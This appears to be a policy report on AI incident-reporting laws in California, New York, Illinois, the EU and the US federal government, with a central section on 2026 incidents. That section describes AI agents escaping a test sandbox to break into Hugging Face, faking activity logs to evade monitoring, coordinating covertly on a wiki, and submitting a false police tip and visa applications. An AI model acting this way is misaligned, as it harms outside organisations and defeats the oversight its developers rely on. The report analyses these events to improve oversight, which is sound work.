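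So far, though, the states have learned from one another's drafting and not from incidents. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, about seven months before California's first annual report on incidents was due. Copying also spread the gaps in SB 53. Because the three states' definitions are similar, if one state misses an event, the other two probably will too. If New York had kept its broader definition, officials could have compared the reports received under broad and narrow definitions, and seen whether the broad one produced too many to handle.

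States could learn more by sharing the reports themselves. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators to do this securely. DIGIT already has discretion to send incident reports and summaries of internal risk to other government bodies. A state with no frontier AI law could then learn about an incident that affected its residents. DIGIT would first have to check how well the other state could protect the report, because the reports are exempt only from New York's public records law.

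## The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026: what the reporting duties produced

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly acted on other organisations' computer systems without permission, mostly during training or testing. SB 53 and the EU AI Act required developers to report certain incidents, but the reporting duties in New York and Illinois had not yet taken effect. California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the most serious case. OpenAI told the European Commission about two cases, though it is unclear whether the law required either report.

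### What happened and who noticed

The main cases were these:

- Hugging Face: in July, OpenAI agents taking an internal hacking test got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, looking for the answers.
- German wiki: from May to July, OpenAI agents used an almost abandoned website for German software developers to exchange messages.
- Break-ins by Claude: in four separate incidents, Anthropic's Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems without permission.
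- Government forms: Claude models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder and submitted 20 visa applications to the US State Department.

| Case | Event | Developer noticed | Notice to an authority | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | By Hugging Face, before 20 July; by OpenAI to the EU, 20 July or later | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
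| German wiki | 11 May–2 July | Some weeks before 5 September | To the EU, by 9 September | 4 September (researchers), 5 September (OpenAI) |
| Three break-ins by Claude | Before late July | Last week of July | Not stated | 30 July |
| Fourth break-in by Claude | January | After the first review | Not stated | September |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | To the police, 7 October | 9 October |
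| Visa applications | Before late September | Late September | By 9 October | 9 October |

The Hugging Face dates come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. Hugging Face found the breach first and stopped it without OpenAI's help, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The blogger thezvi writes in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* that Hugging Face had also reported the hack to the authorities before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

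Four outside researchers exposed the wiki activity. They counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). That is about 277 edits a day on a site that had received about 20 in the previous decade, a figure from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters established that OpenAI's leaders had known about the activity for weeks before the company said anything, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. It is unclear whether they learned of it from the researchers or from their own staff.

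Anthropic reviewed its test records because of OpenAI's disclosure and found cases of its own, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Until that week, neither Anthropic nor the three companies affected had noticed the break-ins, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The review missed a fourth case from January, which Anthropic disclosed in September, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout*.

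### Most of the delay came before anyone knew

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity eight days after its agents first broke into Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face had told the public about the break-in. The researchers' report on the wiki came 116 days after the first edits and 64 days after the agents had stopped. The public did not learn of Anthropic's January break-in for at least seven months.

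The police tip is the clearest example of a report delayed mainly by slow discovery. According to the dates in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". A 72-hour deadline that started at discovery would have saved six of those 81 days. Shorter deadlines therefore do little for cases like this one unless developers also have to monitor their agents.

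In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. The technical report gives these dates:

- 26 May: agents had gained internet access that they were not supposed to have. Around the same time, an internal team saw some of this, as well as an agent using an unauthorised message board.
- 27 June: a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop the test.
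- 5 July: after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They shut it down and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

The leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI admits that some of these early signals could have led to a faster response. It also says that its public products' safeguards would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but the internal test ran without them. A developer can therefore supervise customers' use of a model more closely than its own tests of a more dangerous one.

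AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* quotes a New York Times report that two employees had warned top executives about security months earlier, and that the executives ignored them. An employee who worries about weak security before anything has happened might reasonably be unsure whether SB 53's whistleblower protection applies.

### Why the Hugging Face breach did not meet California's threshold

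On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told an Assembly hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. He was clearly right about three of SB 53's four categories. OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents, but the categories for loss of control and unauthorised access to model weights both require death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The third category requires catastrophic harm, and the harm fell far short of SB 53's definition.

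The deception category is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require harm. The breach seems to have met two of its three conditions.

1. The model must deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The independent investigators at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.
2. The deception must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test measured hacking, not deception. KQED writes that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running, but that is probably too broad a reading of the exception.
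3. The deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. This is the difficult condition. The agents wanted test answers and did limited damage, so an official could reasonably conclude that they had not shown such a risk. However, OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot" for the world and evidence that capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

Snow spoke 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their reports, so he may not have known about the faked logs. A spokesperson for his office later defended the decision, saying SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't address whether the deception was reportable.

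The 15-day deadline would also have been uncertain, because SB 53 doesn't define "discover". If OpenAI had discovered a reportable incident on 20 July, it would have had until 4 August to report it. If it learned about the faked logs only during the later investigation, the 15 days would have started then.

The other cases fit SB 53 even less well. The wiki messages hurt nobody, and the false tip from Anthropic's model never reached investigators because the police website flagged it as spam. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that the State Department didn't process the visa applications because they were incomplete. The model that submitted the tip was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Outsiders can't tell whether training it took more than 10^26 operations, so it might not meet SB 53's definition of a frontier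 model.

### An unreleased model, a released one and the EU duty

The EU's AI Act may not have applied to the Hugging Face breach at all. The model that did most of the damage was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so the Act's exemption for testing before release could cover it.

Küsters, of the think tank CEP, concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the reporting duty. He calls the gap structural because developers, by definition, run their most demanding tests before release. He contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. Bastians and Herbosch reach the opposite conclusion about the breach.

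The best argument for a duty to report is that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part and was already on the market, so the exemption for unreleased models should not apply to it. According to OpenAI, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of the break-in techniques and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public data set. If OpenAI learned of its models' involvement on 20 July, its first report was due by 25 July under the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.

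This makes the duty depend on a detail that had little to do with the danger. If OpenAI had run the test only with the internal model, most of the breach would still have happened, but the legal case for reporting it would have been much weaker. A company that read the duty narrowly could also report only what the released model did, which would give the AI Office an accurate account of the smaller part of the incident.

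The breach would also have to fit the Act's definition of a serious incident. Hugging Face lost private code and some internal data, which might count as serious harm to property. A September case in the AI Incident Database looks easier to classify. OpenAI agents reportedly posted images from ChatGPT users to outside websites 53 times. If the images showed identifiable people in the EU, posting them could well have infringed those people's data protection rights.

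### What OpenAI told the European Commission

OpenAI's reports to the Commission differed from one incident to another.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, confirms that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident but gives no date. The notification doesn't prove that OpenAI thought it had a legal duty to report, since a company may prefer to tell a regulator about an event that is already in the news.

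The Commission has confirmed that it received an incident report about the wiki. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take. He would not say when the report arrived. The Next Web points out that the timing is the main question, because the law requires reports "without undue delay". If OpenAI filed only after the researchers published their findings, the Commission learned about the incident from the press.

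The legal basis for the wiki report is also unclear. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable damage. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* concludes that the incident doesn't fit cleanly in the Code's categories for security breaches or serious harm. But Infobae reports that some agents tried to exploit security flaws in the site, which brings the incident closer to a security breach. Nobody has said publicly whether the agents ran on released models.

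In a third case, known as "RubyGems", OpenAI filed no formal report. A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Regulators can get the facts through such informal contact, but without a formal report they have less to hold a company to if it later changes its account.

OpenAI may therefore have reported more than the law required in the wiki case. That is to its credit, but it means the Commission can't rely on a less cooperative developer to report the same information.

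### Two views of California's silence

One reasonable defence of SB 53's narrow scope is that the law is meant to warn the state about catastrophes, and other laws and agencies already deal with computer crime. Hugging Face went to the authorities, and OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government bodies. The public knew about the break-in within five days. On this view, a report to OES would have added little.

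That defence works only when the victim notices the incident. The companies in Anthropic's first three cases didn't notice, so nobody could have called the police or warned the public. KQED asked how often frontier models had done something similar at developers that chose not to mention it, and neither the California government nor the federal government could answer. In July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such failures, and by September Meta had too. The other developers may have disclosed nothing because their models behaved better, because they did not check, or because they kept quiet about what they found.

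The spokesperson's description of the breach as a cybersecurity incident also leaves out why critics care about it. Besides exposing a failure in the victim's defences, as any hack does, the breach showed that a developer could lose control of its own agents for days without realising it. A law on catastrophic AI risk ought to ensure that governments receive that sort of warning.

Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the breach, which is plausible because the bill defined an incident more broadly. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The law's reporting threshold is so high that companies could comply fully and still file no incident reports.

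### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI published Zaheed Kara's brief on 18 September. Kara notes that the public learned about the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, hacked companies and government evaluators. None of these disclosures came from a mandatory incident report. The table pairs each of his recommendations with the 2026 case that best shows the need for it.

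| Recommendation | Case from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | A spam filter stopped the false police tip before it reached investigators |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The Hugging Face breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI decided what outside investigators could examine |
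| Make it easier to identify whose agent did something | Hugging Face announced its breach four days before OpenAI made the connection |
| Specify what data developers must keep | Researchers had to rebuild deleted wiki pages from the site's edit history |
| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | Anthropic found its first three break-ins in a review that no law required |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and agents regained internet access the next day |

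The second recommendation would do the most to close the gap in the EU, where the exemption for testing is the main obstacle. Küsters suggests that the Commission could clarify the existing duty through the Code or guidance, which would be quicker than amending the Act. But guidance can't override an exemption in the law.

The first recommendation matters more in California because SB 53 already covers some internal use but its injury requirements exclude almost all of the 2026 incidents.

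### Would reports of near misses have helped?

The Hugging Face breach offers a rare chance to test the case for reporting near misses, because OpenAI has published what happened beforehand. An internal team saw unauthorised internet access by a frontier model around 26 May. If California had required any such access to be reported within 15 days, OES should have heard about it by about 10 June, a month before the break-in.

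If the deadline had run only from the security incident that OpenAI opened on 5 July, a 15-day limit would have expired on 20 July, after the breach, and a 72-hour limit on 8 July, three days before the breach. Short deadlines are therefore more useful for near misses than they were for Anthropic's police tip, because a warning can arrive in time to prevent harm.

It is unclear whether OES could have acted on the warning, because SB 53 gives it no power to stop a test. But it might have asked questions, and a legal duty to report would have given OpenAI's staff a reason to tell their superiors what they had seen. A regulator with more reports could also have warned likely targets. Agents had already misused Hugging Face accounts on 26 May, although OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July breach.

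Reports are useful even when they come too late to prevent the next accident. Wei and Heim list several uses for incident information, including testing whether safeguards work and estimating risks for insurance. A record of only disasters would be badly incomplete for both purposes.

The same chronology supports the Frontier Model Forum's concern about the volume of reports. The first sign of the message board, on 12 May, was a note from one agent asking others for a missing file. A rule broad enough to require a report of that note would probably also have required reports of thousands of harmless oddities. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count 3,103 agents on one wiki as one incident or 3,103.

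A reporting duty might also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic searched its old records voluntarily and published embarrassing results. If each discovery had created a legal obligation and a risk of penalties, a more cautious company might not have searched. GovAI's proposed safe harbour is meant to reduce this problem, and data-retention rules would make it harder for companies to avoid the evidence altogether.

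A narrower trigger seems the best compromise. A state could require a report whenever a model gets into someone else's system without permission, or deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, whether or not anyone is hurt. That would have covered the Hugging Face breach, all four of Anthropic's break-ins and the misuse of accounts on 26 May, but not the note about a missing file. It probably wouldn't have covered the police tip either, since anyone can fill in a public form. To cover such cases, a state would need to add a category for false submissions to public bodies.

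### The limits of the outside investigation

No law required an independent investigation, so OpenAI arranged one itself. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the security company CrowdStrike was helping to check its account of what the models had done, and that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, would assess the models' behaviour. The two nonprofits reported that about 1,200 agents had found the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

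The investigation covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. It left out the early signs in May and most of the attack by agents on OpenAI's own network, which lasted from 13 to 19 July. At OpenAI's request, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem.

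These limits still allowed useful work on how the agents behaved and why, but they excluded the questions a regulator would most want answered, such as who knew about the unauthorised access in May and why the tests continued. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI praised the report but said it "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures". OpenAI says it is reviewing its own response separately.

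On 25 September, researchers at a start-up called Parse published a reconstruction of the attack that filled in some of the technical details. OpenAI said their findings were consistent with activity it was already investigating. Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct an agent's actions from the traces it leaves on the internet, but to establish what a company decided internally, an independent investigator would need a legal right to see documents and question staff.

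### OpenAI's promised disclosure framework

When OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident on 5 September, it said it was "past time" to define standards for reporting such behaviour and promised a framework within weeks. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* 11 days later, along with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The framework explains which examples of misalignment the company will report, how it will decide and what each report will include.

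The framework is useful because it covers unexpected behaviour even when it causes no harm, which existing laws mostly do not. Its reports are also public, so other developers and researchers can learn from them, whereas reports under SB 53 are confidential.

It remains voluntary, however. OpenAI decides which incidents count and can change the criteria without asking anyone. No authority can fine it for leaving an incident out, and other developers can adopt different rules or none. In a September post about its own break-ins, Anthropic also referred to criteria for what it reports and when. Later that month it found the false police tip, but the police did not hear about it for another nine days.

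## US federal incident reporting after the revocation of the executive order

After President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, the US government depended on what AI developers chose to tell it. In October 2026, a White House task force told developers they had to report incidents. By early December, the task force did not appear to have named a law requiring this, a penalty for failing to report or a procedure for submitting reports.

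### Voluntary testing after January 2025

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute test their models before and after release. The Trump administration kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI's work includes automated evaluations of general capabilities, according to a March 2026 presentation by its parent agency, NIST (2026).

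These agreements let CAISI's staff test models themselves, whereas BIS, under Executive Order 14110, had only asked companies for the results of their own red-team tests. But developers could choose which models to submit, and a testing agreement is a poor way to learn that a model has misbehaved inside the company or after release.

In June 2026, Trump extended the voluntary approach by ordering a scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) suggests he was reacting to the models' cybersecurity risks. In July, the White House announced a group through which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group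 should help banks and power companies fix vulnerable software, but it doesn't require developers to report what their own agents have done.

CAISI also has little money for its task. The Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* puts CAISI's annual budget at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for the UK's AI Security Institute. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one.

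### Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act

In June 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require developers to report incidents involving models designated by their capabilities. They would have seven days to report an incident to the Commerce Department, which would then have 48 hours to tell Congress.

If a developer's seven days began on 1 March, Commerce would have the report by 8 March and Congress would be notified by 10 March. The developer's deadline would fall between New York's 72 hours and California's 15 days. The notice to Congress is more unusual than the deadline, because California guarantees its legislators only an annual, anonymised summary.

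Designation by capability would address Newsom's complaint that a compute threshold misses small, specialised models. But someone would have to find out what a model can do before designating it. The government might never have designated the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach, because it might not have known that the model existed. CAISI's tests could provide the evidence for a designation, but only for models that companies submit.

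The bill has stalled in Congress, according to Delo. In late November, *United States*, a survey of frontier AI rules by Tam, a Baker McKenzie lawyer, listed incident reporting among several bipartisan federal proposals that had yet to become law. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Moran or another member would have to reintroduce it.

### The Super Intelligence Force's demand

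On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. An executive order of 29 September had made "super intelligence", or SI, the administration's official term for AI, so the group deals with existing systems as well as future ones. Its tasks include reviewing how federal agencies learn of AI-related breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other failures, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

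The group made its demand within days, after Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had submitted visa applications and a false police tip. According to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, which cites Axios, the group said that developers must report incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that this was a critical national security duty, not optional. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the group's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

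The group adopted its charter on 15 October, according to Gold (2026), *White House's AI task force gets to work*. At the same meeting, it put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Michael told the group about his progress on national reporting standards on 12 November, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. He does not seem to have published the standards.

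### Control incidents and control near-misses

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The work began before Anthropic's disclosure. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces it to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and a NIST workshop in May 2026.

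The agencies introduced two terms, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out:

- An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, and their purpose must be to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight.
- An "SI control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

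An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. An event can be both a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target, and a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the problem.

| Event | Control incident | Cybersecurity incident |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents leave a hacking test and break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
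| A Claude model meant to use a practice form submits real visa applications | Probably | Probably not |
| An attacker hides instructions on a web page, and an agent obeys them and leaks data | No | Yes |
| A thief copies a model's weights from a server | No | Yes |

The classification of the visa case follows Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), which points out that a control incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. This makes the federal definition much broader than California's, which covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The federal definition also covers an agent that falsifies its logs to escape monitoring, with no need to show that this raises the risk of catastrophe. An agent's attempt to reach the internet would probably be a near-miss if a network filter stopped it.

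Excluding attacks makes sense in principle, because an agent that obeys a hidden instruction has a different fault from one that exceeds its task unprompted. But the exclusion may be hard to apply in the first days after an event, when the company doesn't yet know whether an attacker was involved. A company could also dispute whether an action was "significant".

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* argues that the agencies wrote mainly for developers and neglected the organisations that agents break into. The writer, who co-founded a security company, estimates that about half of some 30 incidents disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. He wants companies to keep their own logs of what agents do in their systems and to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim rather than as evidence. The agencies do ask developers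 to notify victims and share timelines and transcripts.

### What a developer should do under the practices

Suppose a developer finds that an agent in training has broken into another company's server. The agencies' advice would lead it through roughly these steps:

1. Shut down the affected agent, pause similar ones and revoke any credentials they obtained.
2. Preserve the model weights, intermediate versions and time-stamped logs needed to reconstruct the agent's actions.
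3. Notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those it only passed through on the way to its target.
4. Make any report the law already requires, such as a cybersecurity report to CISA.
5. Voluntarily send details of the control incident to NIST's AI centre (now called CAISSI) and to the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, explaining why the agent acted as it did.
6. Before restarting, check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions.

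The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* also says that developers should tell the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. The sixth step might have changed what happened when OpenAI resumed testing in July.

Reports like these would give the federal government better information than a short notice under SB 53, which doesn't have to explain the cause. But step 5 is voluntary, so the government may not receive them. NIST plans more guidance of this kind. It may add a section on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions to its main incident-response guide, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

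### Is the duty to report binding?

US federal law probably does not require AI companies to report incidents. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, find that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts by their agents. Delo goes further, saying that no federal law or regulation requires developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and notes that the Super Intelligence Force is not a regulator. The group's October statement did not explain how officials would check compliance or what sanctions a company might face, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

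Clayton's remarks support this reading. On 17 October, about a week after the statement, he cited the visa applications as an example of why his group was considering mandatory reporting requirements, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The group would have little need to consider such requirements if developers already had a legal duty to report.

Another vice chair, Scott Kupor, has said that the group will rely on existing criminal and civil laws, with help from the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Legal experts doubt this will work well, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*, because legislators did not write product liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind. The main federal anti-hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally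 gained access without authorisation, and it is hard to say who intended a break-in by an autonomous agent. These laws also mostly punish harm, so they are a weak basis for requiring reports of incidents that cause no serious harm.

On 3 December the Justice Department added some pressure on companies that build or use AI by issuing guidance on how prosecutors should judge their compliance programmes. The guidance emphasises continuing monitoring, independent testing and limits on what AI systems may do without approval. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) notes that this is advice to prosecutors and not a new criminal law.

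The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September, does not require them to notify regulators and sets no reporting deadlines, according to Delo. The signatories promised internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and an independent committee. They have since promised to hire the auditors by the end of 2026 and want the committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. Kupor told CNBC that officials should also be able to verify compliance, according to another MeriTalk article.

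In practice, a large developer may still feel obliged to report, because it may want federal contracts and probably would not want to antagonize the Director of National Intelligence. This pressure is most effective on well-known companies whose incidents are likely to become public anyway.

Michael said on 4 November that the group would set out all the laws and regulations that apply to AI developers "in the next week or two", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. There was no sign of the summary by early December. It would be useful mainly for showing whether the administration believes that any existing law requires incident reports.

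The group must also recommend what role the government should have in overseeing AI. Its 120-day deadline is 1 February 2027 if counted from Trump's announcement, or 12 February if counted from the adoption of the charter on 15 October, as in Ekonomist's *ABD'de bankalar ve enerji şirketlerine "yapay zeka saldırısını bildir" çağrısı*.

### Relief from liability

At the meeting on 12 November, administration officials advised agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months so that AI companies would be more willing to report serious ones, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk. The officials thought older standards for regulatory action might discourage companies from sharing important information.

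Geller's account, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, differs from Bloomberg's. He reports that the group asked regulators not to take action against companies that had reasonable defences but were overwhelmed by an AI-powered attack. This would protect a company such as Hugging Face, but not a developer whose agents had attacked it, so only Bloomberg's version would give developers a reason to report their own failures.

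Hoefer observes that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor, a point also made in earlier proposals for safe harbours. This is a good argument for giving companies some protection when they report. But a safe harbour for voluntary reports has limited effect, because a company that expects an incident to go undiscovered is safer saying nothing.

### The administration's case and its critics

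The administration's main argument is that the United States has to stay ahead in AI. Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high", particularly because of adversaries, and that the country could better deal with AI's risks if it led. Kupor argued that other countries would keep advancing if America slowed. Michael warned that without a framework that gave the public confidence, "535 legislators" might write a law that could kill the industry.

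These are arguments against slowing development, and they are weak objections to a duty to report incidents. Even the much broader quarterly reports that BIS proposed in 2024 would have taken companies little time. Clayton's wish for a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with companies is more relevant, since people may speak less freely to an official who can fine them.

Critics respond that voluntary disclosure has already been slow. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal but waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. In his November announcement, as printed by Random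 Lengths News, Newsom accused Washington of leaving AI companies "to police themselves".

The lack of a duty to report incidents also weakens US diplomacy. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for the United States and China to tell each other about AI incidents. Delo notes that both governments first need a way to get this information from their own companies.

Some developers also want legislation. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has published a five-part proposal for what an AI law should include.

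### Federal attempts to override state laws

State laws matter more without a federal duty to report incidents, and the administration and parts of the industry have tried to limit them. In March 2025, Google asked the White House to support federal pre-emption, under which federal law would displace state laws on frontier models. It also warned against "overbroad disclosure requirements", according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

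In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Justice Department announced it on 9 January 2026. A broader Super Intelligence Task Force has since taken over its work and also coordinates the lawsuits the department brings over AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

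An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, and none appears to have displaced the reporting duties in California, New York or Illinois as of early December.

The November elections make pre-emption by Congress less likely, at least without a federal reporting duty in exchange. Soon after the vote, Novak reported in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* that the Democrats had won at least 54 Senate seats and 252 House seats, with two Senate races and 25 House races still uncalled. They will control both houses from January. Even if they won every uncalled race, they would not have the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate or the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. A federal reporting law would therefore need Republican votes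 and probably Trump's signature.

California and New York could also each agree to accept federal reporting in place of their own if the federal standard were equivalent. The October practices would probably not qualify, because they make reporting voluntary, while the states require it. Michael's process might qualify if it required reports of at least the same incidents, though only New York would be certain to receive copies.

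## Training compute as the trigger for reporting

Executive Order 14110, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 all use training compute to decide which models or developers have to report. Compute serves as a proxy for dangerous capabilities, which nobody can test before a model exists. Developments since 2024 have made it a less reliable proxy.

### The case for compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend the measure in detail. They start from scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction errors shrink as its developer uses more compute. Fewer errors tend to mean better capabilities, which tend to mean more risk because people can misuse the model for worse purposes and more of them come to depend on it. All three relationships are imprecise, so they call compute only a "very crude proxy" for risk.

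Heim and Koessler still prefer training compute as the trigger for practical reasons. A developer can estimate the compute for a run before it starts, whereas test results come later. A developer that uses less compute to stay under a threshold will get a weaker model unless its methods improve. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model or its data. A compute threshold also spares most small developers, because large runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in rented chips and 10^25 about $7 million, assuming an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they admit is optimistic.

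Proponents want to use training compute as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold would notify the government and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. A crude filter is easier to accept for a reporting duty than for a licence, because a developer whose harmless model exceeds the threshold loses only some time on paperwork.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a reply to critics after the veto of SB 1047, argues that a company is very unlikely to hide a large training run. It would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government, with a good chance of getting caught. That seems right for an outright lie, but the argument is less reassuring about a company that trains in its own data centre and estimates its compute in its own favour.

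### How many models are above the thresholds

The best public counts come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models and their training compute. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler used its data to name four models above 10^25 FLOP, and thought there might be a handful more. No developer had then officially reported a model above 10^26 FLOP. The first model above that level in Epoch's data was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

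By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that it could not rule out. It put only two above 10^26, Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It does not appear to have published a newer count, so any figure for the end of 2026 has to come from forecasts. The table combines these counts with the median forecasts in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) and a separate study, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025).

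| Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | A handful | None officially reported | Heim and Koessler |
| June 2025 | 33, and possibly 22 more | 2, one of them speculative | Epoch AI, count |
| By 2026 | No forecast | 10 | Epoch AI, forecast |
| By the start of 2027 | No forecast | About 30 | Epoch AI, forecast |
| By 2028 | No forecast | 80 | Epoch AI, forecast |
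| By the end of 2028 | 165 | 81 | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
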